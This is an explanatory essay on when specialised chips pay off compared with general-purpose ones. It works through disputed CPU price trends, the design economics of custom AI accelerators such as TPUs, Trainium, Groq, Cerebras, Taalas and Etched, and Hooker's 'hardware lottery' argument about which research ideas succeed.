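The 8 per cent figure is disputed. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) argues that the official index missed most of the improvement after Intel changed how it set prices. The index tracks the price of each chip model. In the early 2000s Intel cut the price of an old model when a better one came out, and the index recorded the cut. By 2006 Intel was leaving old prices alone and selling the better model for about what the old one had cost. Buyers still got more for the same money, but no single model became cheaper. Within a year of launch, Intel had cut the price of every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 10 per cent of those introduced in 2012.

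Byrne and his co-authors instead compared the prices of newly introduced models, adjusting for each model's scores on tests of typical computing tasks. They found that prices fell by 43 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell by 8 per cent a year. In a later version of the paper, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) revised these figures to 42 and 6 per cent for 2009 to 2013.

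If prices fall by 43 per cent a year, a dollar buys about 75 per cent more performance each year. Thompson and Spanuth's chart labels their 48 per cent as a yearly fall in price too, so it converts to 92 per cent. With both rates converted, the formula gives the volume needed for a tenfold speed-up as about 340,000 chips in the early 2000s and 270,000 a decade later, compared with the original 167,000 and 27,000. So if Byrne and his co-authors are right, there was hardly any shift towards specialised chips in those years, at least for this reason.

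Thompson and Spanuth mention the dispute in a note. They also give a second measure, the standard test on which ordinary processors had improved by 52 per cent a year. After 2005 the yearly gain fell to 22 per cent. At that rate, a specialised chip with a tenfold speed-up pays off at about 74,000 chips, which is still less than half the number needed at the peak.

Byrne and colleagues used a version of the test that gives more credit for extra cores, the separate processors on one chip, and found that performance improved by 32 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013. Extra cores help only with programs that can split up their work. Those are largely the same programs that would suit a specialised chip, so the faster rate is arguably the right one for this decision. General-purpose chips improved more slowly than in the 1990s on all of these performance tests, but the drop from a million chips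 to 81,000 depends on the lowest available estimate of the rate of improvement.

### The same calculation for AI chips

A specialised chip for AI work now has to compete with GPUs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36 to 66 per cent. That is almost exactly the rate Thompson and Spanuth used for the period when CPUs were improving fastest. The average covers custom chips as well as GPUs, but most of the spending went to Nvidia, whose flagship chips alone improved by about 47 per cent a year on Epoch's figures.

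Design costs have risen far more than general prices. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's first chip could have cost more than $500 million to design. This is a press estimate, and other designs may cost much less. The chips are also far more expensive to make. Epoch AI puts the manufacturing cost of Google's seventh-generation TPU at $4,600 to $5,500. With a unit cost of $5,000 and the same four years of use, the formula gives the following.

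| | CPU case, early 2000s | AI chip case, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design cost (F) | $30 million | $500 million |
| Cost to make one chip (k) | $50 | $5,000 |
| Design cost as a number of chips (F/k) | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly improvement of the chip to beat | 48% | 49% |
| Chips needed for a twofold speed-up | 1,000,000 | about 174,000 |
| Years of use implied | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The design costs nearly 17 times as much, but the threshold is lower because each chip costs 100 times as much to make. In the formula, F matters only relative to k. A $500 million design costs as much as making 100,000 AI chips, whereas the $30 million design cost as much as making 600,000 CPUs. The implied 3.2 years of use is also realistic, since Epoch thinks AI chips typically last three to six years.

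The number of chips needed to justify a specialised design is sensitive to the inputs. It is 96,000 if GPUs improve by only 36 per cent a year, and about 420,000 if they improve by 66 per cent. Doubling the design cost to $1 billion, to allow for software and supporting equipment, doubles the threshold to nearly 350,000.

The largest buyers use far more chips than any of these numbers. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had installed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. At that volume, a $500 million design adds $357 to each chip, less than a tenth of the roughly $4,000 that each one costs Amazon. For a company that wanted 100,000 chips, the design would add $5,000 to each, more than doubling the cost. For a laboratory that wanted 5,000, it would add $100,000 to each, T would be 42 years, and the break-even speed-up would be over a million.

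Beyond a certain volume, the design cost barely affects the speed-up a custom chip needs to be worth building. On the table's figures, a buyer of 1.4 million chips needs a speed-up of 1.58. A buyer of infinitely many would still need 1.53, because GPUs keep improving while the custom chip does not.

GPUs also keep improving while a specialised chip is being designed. Suppose a company sets out to design a chip twice as fast as the GPU now on sale at the same price. If the design takes 15 months, as the first TPU did, and GPUs improve at 49 per cent a year, the finished chip will be only 1.2 times as good as the GPU then on sale. The chip may also fail to work when it comes back from tape-out, the last stage of design, in which the company sends the finished plan to a factory. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025) reports that tape-out typically costs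 tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a chip, and that if the chip fails, the company must find the fault and repeat the process. Another six months of GPU improvement would eliminate the remaining advantage.

In practice, designers try to beat the GPUs they expect to compete with, and GPUs don't improve smoothly. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the previous one. A custom chip released just before Blackwell would have faced very different competition in its first year from one released just after.

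### Paying for the design or paying Nvidia's margin

By its published specifications, Amazon's Trainium2 performs only about two-thirds as many calculations per second as Nvidia's older H100. But Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, while an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. On Epoch AI's figures, Trainium2 provides 4.4 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, or 4.0 times with $357 per chip added for the design. It provides less than twice as much per dollar as Nvidia's newer GB300. Under the formula, Amazon should never have built Trainium2, because the break-even speed-up is always more than 1.

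Thompson and Spanuth assumed equal profit margins on general-purpose and specialised chips, which was reasonable when both came from outside suppliers. A company that designs its own chip avoids much of the supplier's margin. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and that buyers pay $33,000 to $42,000 per chip when it is sold as part of a larger system, as it usually is. The comparison leaves out networking, and peak performance is often well above what a program achieves. Still, a gap that size would pay for a lot of design work.

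This saving has little to do with the efficiency a chip gains from doing fewer things. Amazon could have got much of it by designing its own ordinary GPU. If Nvidia halved its prices, much of the case for Trainium2 would disappear without any change to either chip. OpenAI also saw its chip partly as a way to strengthen its bargaining position with suppliers, according to TechNode's account of the Reuters report. The spread of custom AI chips is therefore weaker evidence for the benefits of specialised hardware than it may seem.

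### Rewriting the software

A new kind of chip usually can't run existing programs, so someone has to rewrite them. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $11 a line. They base this on a programmer who costs $97,500 a year with taxes and benefits, works 1,780 hours a year and writes five lines an hour. A program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1.1 million to rewrite, and Microsoft Office, with some 45 million lines, about $500 million.

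In the formula, the cost of rewriting the software is added to F. For the smaller program, it raises a $30 million design cost by less than 4 per cent. For Office, it would raise the design cost nearly eighteenfold, and the number of chips needed for a twofold speed-up would rise from 81,000 to about 1.4 million. The whole cost of the rewrite is counted here against a single generation of chip. If the next generation can run the same code, the owner can spread the cost over both, so a company that expects to keep making chips has good reason to keep them compatible.

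Some chips that were fast in theory have failed partly because they were hard to program. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. IBM ended the line three years later, partly because programmers found it so hard to use. GPUs were also hard to program for anything other than drawing images. Nearly every computer already had one, but only the most determined programmers used them for other work until Nvidia and others created languages for it. The number of other programs that ran on GPUs then grew quickly.

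The cost of rewriting programs also discourages companies from switching back. Suppose a company spends $10 million moving its programs to a specialised chip, and general-purpose chips later become slightly better value. Moving back might cost another $10 million, so the company keeps the specialised chip until switching would save more than that. Two companies with the same needs and facing the same prices can therefore sensibly use different chips, only because they started with different ones. Cheaper programming would make it easier to switch in either direction.

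Thompson and Spanuth worry that specialisation could hinder the eventual replacement of silicon. When nearly everyone used similar processors, the inventor of a better one could make it run existing programs and expect the whole market to follow. If users are spread across many incompatible chips, each group will have to rewrite its software before switching. Fewer will switch, so investors will have less reason to pay for the research.

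### Has computing fragmented?

In 2018, for the first time, new machines on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors than from general-purpose ones. Thompson and Spanuth expected large technology companies to design their own specialised chips, and several have. Epoch AI estimates that Google's spending on its TPUs rose from a little over $7 billion in 2024 to around $12 billion in 2025. At the end of 2025, Google had more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, a lead that Epoch AI attributes to the TPUs.

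Yet most of the industry still buys the same kind of chip from one company. In Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, Nvidia accounts for about 65 per cent of the AI computing capacity that the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had roughly a fifth, and Amazon, with its Trainium chips, about 5 per cent. GPUs have followed much the same cycle that once made CPUs cheap. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from about $11 billion in the year to January 2023 to over $100 billion two years later, and performance per dollar has kept rising with it. An improvement to the GPU now reaches many users at once, a benefit that Thompson and Spanuth thought computing was losing.

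Chipmakers have also added specialised circuits to general-purpose chips, which avoids splitting the market. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, a trade-press account of the 2018 paper, pointed out that Nvidia had begun putting circuits for neural networks inside GPUs that could still run scientific simulations. CPU makers were adding blocks for encryption and graphics. Buyers get part of the gain from specialised hardware, while the manufacturer still spreads the design cost over all its customers.

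The financial part of the forecast has been the least accurate. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, on existing trends, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032. They took this as proof that the trends could not continue, and expected manufacturers to slow down sharply. Many of their interviewees doubted that shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be worthwhile. Manufacturers have since mass-produced 5- and 3-nanometre chips.

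This may be partly because they expected specialised chips to use older, cheaper manufacturing processes and so contribute little to the cost of new ones. AI chips have instead helped fund new processes. Each new TPU generation has tended to use a more advanced process, and buyers have been willing to pay for it. The same factories can make CPUs, so people who rely on CPUs may be getting some benefit from the money spent on AI chips. How much is hard to say, because sales and prices of AI chips reveal little about whether a bank's database or a climate model runs any faster as a result.

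In the 2021 version, Thompson and Spanuth predicted that future chips would be more specialised than GPUs, because even small production runs would recover their costs. That may still be true of a $30 million design on an older process. A $500 million design at the leading edge needs a very large market or a very rich owner. The custom chips that Google and Amazon have made in large numbers can run many different neural networks, and both companies rent them to outside customers.

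## How specialised are the chips that run AI today?

The chips that run AI range from GPUs, which can switch to a different model as soon as it loads, to a card from the Toronto start-up Taalas that can only ever run one language model. Nearly all of them spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. They differ mainly in where they store the model's weights, because moving the weights to the arithmetic circuits often takes longer than the arithmetic.

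A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the chip has to use every weight in the model, or at least every weight in the parts of the model that the token needs. If the weights sit in separate memory, this limits the speed for a single user:

maximum tokens per second = bytes the memory can deliver per second / bytes of weights used per token

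Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 billion bytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H200 GPU can read about 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it can't give one user more than 300 tokens a second at that precision. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that its chip, at close to 17,000 tokens a second, is 73 times as fast as an H200, which implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200. At that speed the H200 would use less than 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. A designer can raise the limit by keeping the weights closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic, but this leaves the owner less free to change them.

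### GPUs and TPUs

A GPU's silicon fixes the number of arithmetic units, the number formats they support and the sizes of the caches. Software determines nearly everything else. The same Nvidia or AMD chip can train a model, run it or simulate the weather, and researchers can usually try a new kind of network straight away by writing new code. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software, need some conversion before they run on ROCm, AMD's equivalent. This makes changing supplier expensive but doesn't restrict what either company's chips can compute.

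Even so, GPUs have become more specialised. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B300 does 64-bit arithmetic at about a thirtieth of the speed of the slightly earlier B200, presumably because AI programs use numbers with far fewer bits and Nvidia wanted the chip space for processing those. A climate modeller who needs 64-bit arithmetic could still run a program on a B300, but the B200 would be a better choice.

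Google's TPUs are more specialised. Much of the chip is still a fixed systolic array, which doesn't need to access memory during a multiplication, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. The owner can load any neural network that Google's compiler can translate, and programmers can write it in PyTorch or JAX, two widely used toolkits for building networks. But Google Cloud advises against using TPUs for programs that branch frequently, for high-precision arithmetic, or for networks whose main training loop contains custom operations. Most of these programs would run on a TPU in some form, but too slowly to justify the cost of renting it.

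Google's latest generation of TPUs has separate chips for training and inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes the TPU 8t for training, which has more arithmetic capacity and faster links between chips, and the TPU 8i for inference, which has faster memory. Google's first TPU could only do inference and the second added training, according to the chip-industry blog Introl, so the company has partly returned to separating the two tasks.

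The new division is much looser, though. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, a form of training. Google has since announced two more versions, one for confidential inference and small training runs and one with twice the 8i's computing power and on-chip memory. The same page lists all four as "coming soon", so for now customers rent the older Ironwood and Trillium TPUs, which handle both training and inference.

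The 8i is specialised partly in how much memory it has on the chip. It has 384 megabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. Vahdat says Google chose that size to fit the KV cache of reasoning models, which stores intermediate results about the text so far so that the model doesn't have to calculate them again. If a future kind of model needs no such cache, the owner can use the memory for something else, but Google will have paid for more of it than the chip needs. Designers have to guess the right proportions years ahead. Vahdat says that Google foresaw the growth in demand for inference "several years ago", and that hardware takes much longer to develop than software.

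### Groq and Cerebras

GPUs and TPUs keep most of a model's weights in stacks of memory beside the processor. The American companies Groq and Cerebras rely instead on SRAM, a fast and expensive kind of memory on the same silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Reuters describes Groq's first processor and Cerebras's chips as SRAM-heavy.

SRAM takes up a lot of space. Groq's first chip had about 230 megabytes of it, so even at 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 35 chips. Groq's compiler schedules every movement of data in advance, which makes the chips fast at a fixed sequence of steps but poorly suited to programs whose next step depends on the result of the last one. The owner can switch to a different model by compiling it for the chips and, if it is larger, connecting more of them.

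Cerebras makes a chip 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, according to *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024). That memory can hold Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, and the company's service ran the model at 1,800 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 70B ran at 450 tokens a second. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it would need at least four of the chips.

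*Hardwired*, a March 2026 analysis from the newsletter AI Central, points out that Cerebras still loads a model's weights as software. Its chip can run any compatible model that fits, and can also train models. A buyer can therefore get several times the H200's speed for a single user without committing to one model or to inference.

### Llama 3.1 8B as a circuit

Taalas has gone much further. Its first chip, the HC1, contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. According to AI Central, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. Since the weights never move, the card doesn't need separate high-speed memory or liquid cooling, and it draws about 200 watts.

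Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives the HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens a second per user. For the same model, The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq. Taalas measured its own chip and Nvidia's B200, and took the figures for Groq and Cerebras from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services.

The owner of an HC1 can still choose what to ask it and how much text it should consider at once. The owner can also add small adapters, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjust the model without changing the weights in the ROM. Many of the grids of weights in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights each. If W is one of these grids and x is the list of numbers coming into it, the model normally calculates Wx. With an adapter, it calculates

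Wx + B(Ax)

where A has, for example, 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together A and B contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W, so they fit in a small amount of ordinary on-chip memory. An adapter might make the model write in a company's house style or get better at sorting insurance claims. It can't add layers to the model or turn it into a different one.

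Taalas has to make a new chip to change the model. Bajic told Reuters that the company builds a nearly complete chip of roughly 100 layers and then customises two of the metal layers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, takes about two months to produce a version for a particular model, compared with roughly six months for a processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

Taalas can therefore spread the cost of a narrow chip's base design, and of most of its masks, over every model it puts on that base. Only the cost of the last two layers has to be recovered from a single model. Until the factory adds those layers, the chips aren't specific to Llama or any other model.

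The base design still contains guesses that can turn out badly. No standard format for very short numbers existed when Taalas began work, so it invented a 3-bit one and combined it with 6-bit weights. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model's answers worse than on a GPU. AI Central notes that Heise, a German technology publisher, doubted the chip was suited to anything more demanding than casual conversation. A new pair of metal layers can't fix the loss of quality, and Taalas is moving to a standard 4-bit format in its second base design, the HC2.

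Size is the other restriction. The HC1 is 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece, and it holds 8 billion weights. The HC2 is meant for models with about 20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. A model with a trillion weights would need about 50 HC2 chips, each holding different weights and passing results along quickly, which AI Central considers much harder to engineer than anything Taalas has shown so far. In February 2026, Taalas planned a mid-sized model for the spring and a frontier model for the winter. In August, the only Taalas chip described in *AMD macht ernst* (Stephan, Köhler and Walter, 2026) was still the one with Llama 3.1.

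### Speed per user and cost per token

A chip that gives each user 73 times as many tokens a second doesn't necessarily produce 73 times as many tokens for the same money. The H200 is slow for one user because it spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. If 50 people are using the same model, the GPU can read each weight once and apply it to all 50 conversations. Each person gets a slower answer, but the total output rises many times over because the GPU uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle. Suppose each of the 50 users gets 150 tokens a second instead of 230. The GPU then produces 7,500 tokens a second in total, and the 73-fold gap shrinks to about twofold, if 17,000 tokens a second is also the most that one HC1 can produce across all its users.

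The published cost estimates differ less than the speeds do. AI Central gives Taalas's claimed cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with roughly two cents for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on similar open models. That makes Taalas about 2.7 times cheaper, a much smaller gap than Bajic's claim that the system costs 20 times less to build might suggest. Groq was charging customers six cents for Llama 3.1 8B, but that price may include a profit.

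Taalas's figure also depends on keeping the card busy. At 17,000 tokens a second, a card running day and night produces about 61 million tokens an hour. At 0.75 cents per million, that comes to 46 cents an hour, or about $4,000 a year, to cover the card, its share of a server and the electricity. Ten cards and their server draw 2,500 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for each card costs about $220 a year. The owner has to pay nearly all of the rest whether or not anybody uses the model, so if demand falls by half, the cost per token almost doubles. The owner of a half-idle GPU can load a more popular model, which isn't possible on a Taalas card.

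So it matters how long people keep using one model. AI Central argues that companies often keep a version for months or years after building products around it, and that some users complained when OpenAI moved them from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This is a fair point about large models that people have grown used to, but it is less convincing for Llama 3.1 8B, which was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. A compressed version of that model runs, though slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card.

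High speed for one user can be worth paying for, for example when a program calls a model hundreds of times in a row and each call depends on the previous answer. The program has to wait for every answer, and a slow chip's ability to serve other people in the meantime doesn't shorten that wait. But people read far more slowly than 17,000 tokens a second, so in a chat window they wouldn't notice most of the difference between Taalas and Cerebras.

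AI Central reported in March 2026 that all of Taalas's performance figures came from the company and that nobody had yet published independent tests. Outsiders could try a public web demonstration, which Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, thought so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot. The demonstration can confirm that answers arrive quickly, but it doesn't show the card's power consumption, its cost or how many people it can serve at once.

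### Etched and the transformer

Etched, a start-up in San Jose, decided that its own chip was too narrow. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all well-known language models. Sohu would leave out the circuits that only other networks needed and use the space for more arithmetic circuits. Customers would lose very little as long as transformers remained dominant.

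Etched had a working chip by June 2026, when it announced that its systems were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, and that their design would support "models of all shapes" (Etched, 2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, describes this as a pivot from chips for specific models to accelerators for a variety of architectures.

Mamba is the important name on that list because it isn't a transformer. When a transformer produces a token, it compares that position with every earlier one, so it has to store something about each earlier token, and the work grows as the text gets longer. Mamba keeps a summary h of fixed size and updates it at each step. In simplified form,

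h(new) = A × h(old) + B × x

where x is the current input, and A and B are grids of numbers that determine how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the input to add. A circuit that could only compare a token with all the earlier ones would be no help with this. A chip that runs Mamba must therefore have arithmetic that software can arrange in more than one way.

Etched's statement doesn't give the chip's speed on Mamba, so the chip may still run transformers much faster. Supporting other networks may also have required few changes to the design, since they, like transformers, do most of their work in matrix multiplication. Deutscher reports that the advantage Etched now emphasises is that its arithmetic circuits run at less than half the voltage of most AI accelerators. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage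 cuts that energy to about a quarter, a saving that doesn't depend on restricting the chip to one kind of model.

Buyers seem to like the broader product, though the evidence is limited. Etched says it has signed more than $1 billion in contracts. Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, was already an investor, so it had a financial interest in Etched's success. Jane Street installed a rack in July 2026 and then led an investment round that valued Etched at $21 billion.

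Etched backed away from a single architecture, while Taalas went ahead with a single model, which is a far narrower choice. This is probably because Etched had to guess further ahead. It took three years to deliver its first rack, so a transformer-only chip would have relied on a guess about what people would be running several years later. Taalas can wait until a model exists and has users, then print it onto chips in two months. If it chooses badly, it loses one batch of chips and can use the same base for the next model.

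### Why GPU makers are buying narrower designs

Both of the main GPU makers have paid for technology that is more specialised than a GPU. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's inference technology, reportedly for $20 billion, and AI Central says that much of Groq's design team also moved to Nvidia. By March 2026 Nvidia had presented the Groq 3, an inference processor that uses the technology.

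AMD followed in August by agreeing to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November 2026 without disclosing the price, according to the German report *AMD-Aktie* (2026). The Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. *AMD cumpără Taalas pentru 2,9 miliarde de dolari*, from the Romanian business paper Capital, also gives a figure of about $2.9 billion. If these reports are right, the unconditional part of the price is about $1.5 billion, roughly seven times the $219 million that Taalas had raised from investors.

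Neither company appears to be giving up on GPUs. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs in complete systems. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying in July that "there's no one-size-fits-all" in chips. She also expected GPUs to keep the majority of the AI chip market because they can support newly developed models. Su has a commercial interest in this forecast because AMD sells GPUs, but the company has also invested in more specialised chips.

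Nvidia accounted for roughly two-thirds of new AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Voronoi, which supports her view of the present. Its share of spending was probably even higher because of its profit margin. The figures cover a single quarter and don't separate training from inference, where more specialised chips have the best chance of competing.

The newer designs still involve much less money than GPUs. AI Central describes a February 2026 agreement in which Meta committed to up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, worth up to an estimated $100 billion over several years. Etched's signed contracts are worth about a hundredth of that. Taalas spent $30 million bringing out its first product.

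### Task, method or model

The table shows what each design fixes and what its owner can still change.

| Chip | Fixed in the silicon | What the owner can still change | What it does badly or can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Types of arithmetic unit, lengths of number, caches | The program, the model, and whether to train or run it | Long chains of unpredictable steps; 64-bit work on some new models |
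| Google TPUs | Large multiplier arrays, balance of memory and arithmetic | The neural network, its weights, and whether to train or run it | Frequent branching, high precision, custom training operations |
| Cerebras | A huge grid of cores with memory beside them | The model, its weights, and whether to train or run it | Models too large for the memory, unless the owner adds chips |
| Groq's first chip | Arithmetic and memory that follow a schedule set in advance | The model and its weights | Training; large models on a few chips |
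| Etched | Low-voltage arithmetic for inference | The model, including some that aren't transformers | Training is outside its stated purpose |
| Taalas HC1 | The weights and structure of Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts, length of context, small adapters | Any other model |

GPUs are the least specialised of these chips, since they only need work that can be split into many similar pieces. TPUs and Cerebras's chips are specialised for a method, neural networks that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and a TPU would lose much of its value if AI moved to something else. Groq's and Etched's chips are specialised mainly for one task, inference. Etched's Sohu would also have been limited to one method, the transformer, but Etched dropped that restriction before it had a customer. The HC1 is specialised for a single model. None of these chips is limited to serving a particular ultimate goal.

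## Does hardware decide which ideas succeed?

Most AI chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers and much worse at other work. A researcher whose new method relies mainly on such multiplications can test it without much computing time, while one whose method needs something else may never give it a fair test. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

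If she is right, compute could be usable for any goal and still run some methods far more efficiently than others. How much this matters for neutrality depends on how strong the effect is and whether particular goals need the less efficient methods.

### Hooker's argument

The essay is partly a history, but its argument has roughly this structure:

1. Researchers can only try an idea properly if it runs at a price they can afford.
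2. Chipmakers design for uses that already have paying customers.
3. So an idea that doesn't suit today's chips may fail whether or not it is any good.
4. An idea's success is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the ideas that failed.

Hooker says chipmakers are cautious because mistakes are expensive. She estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it only pays for itself if people use it for the same purpose for more than three years. Few companies would take that risk for an untested idea. Machine learning researchers have little influence over chip design, so they treat the hardware as fixed and look for ideas that run well on it.

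An idea's success can be weak evidence of its quality even if hardware is only one of the things that matter. In a hypothetical case, among ideas that suit current chips, a better idea has a 90 per cent chance of catching on and a worse one has a 60 per cent chance. Someone who thought an idea equally likely to be better or worse, and then saw it catch on, should raise the probability that it is better only from 50 to 60 per cent. If every idea had suitable hardware and the worse ones caught on only 10 per cent of the time, that probability should rise to 90 per cent. Good hardware can therefore make success less informative just by giving mediocre ideas a decent chance.

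### Babbage's engine and the wait for parallel chips

Hooker's oldest case is the Analytical Engine, which Babbage never built, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. About a century later, when engineers had electronic parts to build with, they rediscovered some of its principles, including conditional branching, which lets a machine choose its next step based on an earlier result.

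This is a good example of an idea that came before the hardware it needed, but hardly of a hardware lottery, because no rival design for a universal computer won in the nineteenth century by working better with brass gears. To show that hardware made the wrong idea succeed, a case must include an idea that lost but would have won if people had been using different machines.

Neural networks are a closer example because they had a rival, symbolic AI. Most AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic: programmers wrote facts and if-then rules for a machine to reason with. LISP and Prolog, which AI students usually had to learn, suited this work well. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and most people who worked on them used general-purpose languages such as C++.

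By 1989 researchers had most of the components of a modern image-recognition network, including backpropagation and convolutional networks. Backpropagation, which different people invented in 1963, 1976 and 1988, adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights to every part of a picture. Yet Hooker writes that most of the field took about three decades to accept deep neural networks as a promising direction, and she largely blames the CPU. Neural networks depend on multiplying grids of numbers, which on a CPU meant moving a lot of data through a narrow connection to memory.

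Some companies built parallel machines in the 1980s, but they designed most of them, including the Connection Machine of 1985, for logic programs. The Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt when its military research funding ran out. A few chips for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but these also failed, because there was no consumer market to pay for improvements. GPUs had such a market in video games, and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks.

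Hooker illustrates the difference with two papers. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, by her count, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one GPU contains many small arithmetic units. But the task and the general method stayed the same while the hardware changed, so this is the closest the essay comes to an experiment. The method worked on both kinds of chip, but more laboratories could afford to run it on GPUs.

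Neural networks lost on one kind of hardware and won on another, but they are an imperfect counterfactual because everything else about computing also changed in the meantime. If CPUs improved at the rates Thompson and Spanuth cite, 52 per cent a year until 2005 and 22 per cent after that, they were about 3,300 times faster in 2012 than in 1989. A training run that took a day on a 2012 CPU would have taken nearly nine years on a 1989 one. Researchers in 1989 also had far fewer digital pictures to train networks on. A parallel chip made with 1989's transistors would have helped, but probably not enough to bring the results of 2012 forward by two decades.

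### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are Hooker's example of an idea that may be losing now. In an ordinary convolutional network, each step multiplies single numbers and adds up the results. Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, replace each number with a small grid of numbers, which can hold information about how part of an object is positioned as well as whether it is there. Their inventors hoped they would cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts fit together. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) describes the basic step of a capsule convolution as multiplying one small grid by another.

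*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes Paul Barham and Michael Isard's attempt to run capsule networks efficiently. Capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs, the accelerators that almost all machine learning research used.

Much of the trouble came from software. Writing fast code for an accelerator is so difficult that software makers hand-tune a small set of popular operations, and everyone else has to build programs from those. The best way Barham and Isard found to run capsules in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main toolkits, was to rearrange the data to fit the existing operations, which meant copying about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed.

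Nothing in the arithmetic makes this waste necessary. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids takes 64 multiplications and uses 32 numbers, whereas an ordinary step takes one multiplication and uses two numbers. The capsule version therefore does four times as much arithmetic for each number it loads, and that should suit a GPU well, because loading numbers is usually the expensive part. (Capsule networks also have a routing stage, which repeatedly adjusts the connections between capsules and may be harder to speed up.)

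This is strong evidence that an unusual idea can be hard to try for reasons unrelated to its quality, but it is no evidence that the better idea lost. Hooker leaves open whether capsule networks are the future of computer vision, and their slow code doesn't show that they are. She also acknowledges the general difficulty, writing that "it is hard to model the counterfactual".

### Do chips follow ideas or lead them?

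Chipmakers also respond to ideas that have already succeeded. Google began its first TPU in late 2013, after neural networks had started to do well at recognising images, and Etched supported Mamba before delivering its first rack. Hooker gives two more examples, both methods of compressing neural networks that chips handled badly in 2020: deleting individual weights wherever they fall, and storing different weights with different numbers of bits. She expected the next few generations of hardware to fix this, because so many people already agreed that the methods were useful.

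That is some reassurance for popular ideas, but an idea must first become popular on hardware that doesn't suit it. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the resulting feedback loop in a post on Computer Architecture Today, SIGARCH's blog. They write that chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build chips even more specialised for them. Researchers have learned to turn other problems into chains of matrix multiplications because they can then use decades of work on compilers and accelerators. Both authors work for a company that makes such accelerators, so self-interest doesn't easily explain their criticism.

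They also consider the reply that deep learning "won fair and square". On this view, which they associate with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, the methods that gain most from extra computing power win in the end, and neural networks have gained enormously from it. A single dominant type of hardware could make competition fairer, since everyone tests ideas on the same machines. But in practice, extra computing power has meant more GPUs and TPUs, so researchers have not been able to show whether another method would gain more from a different kind of chip.

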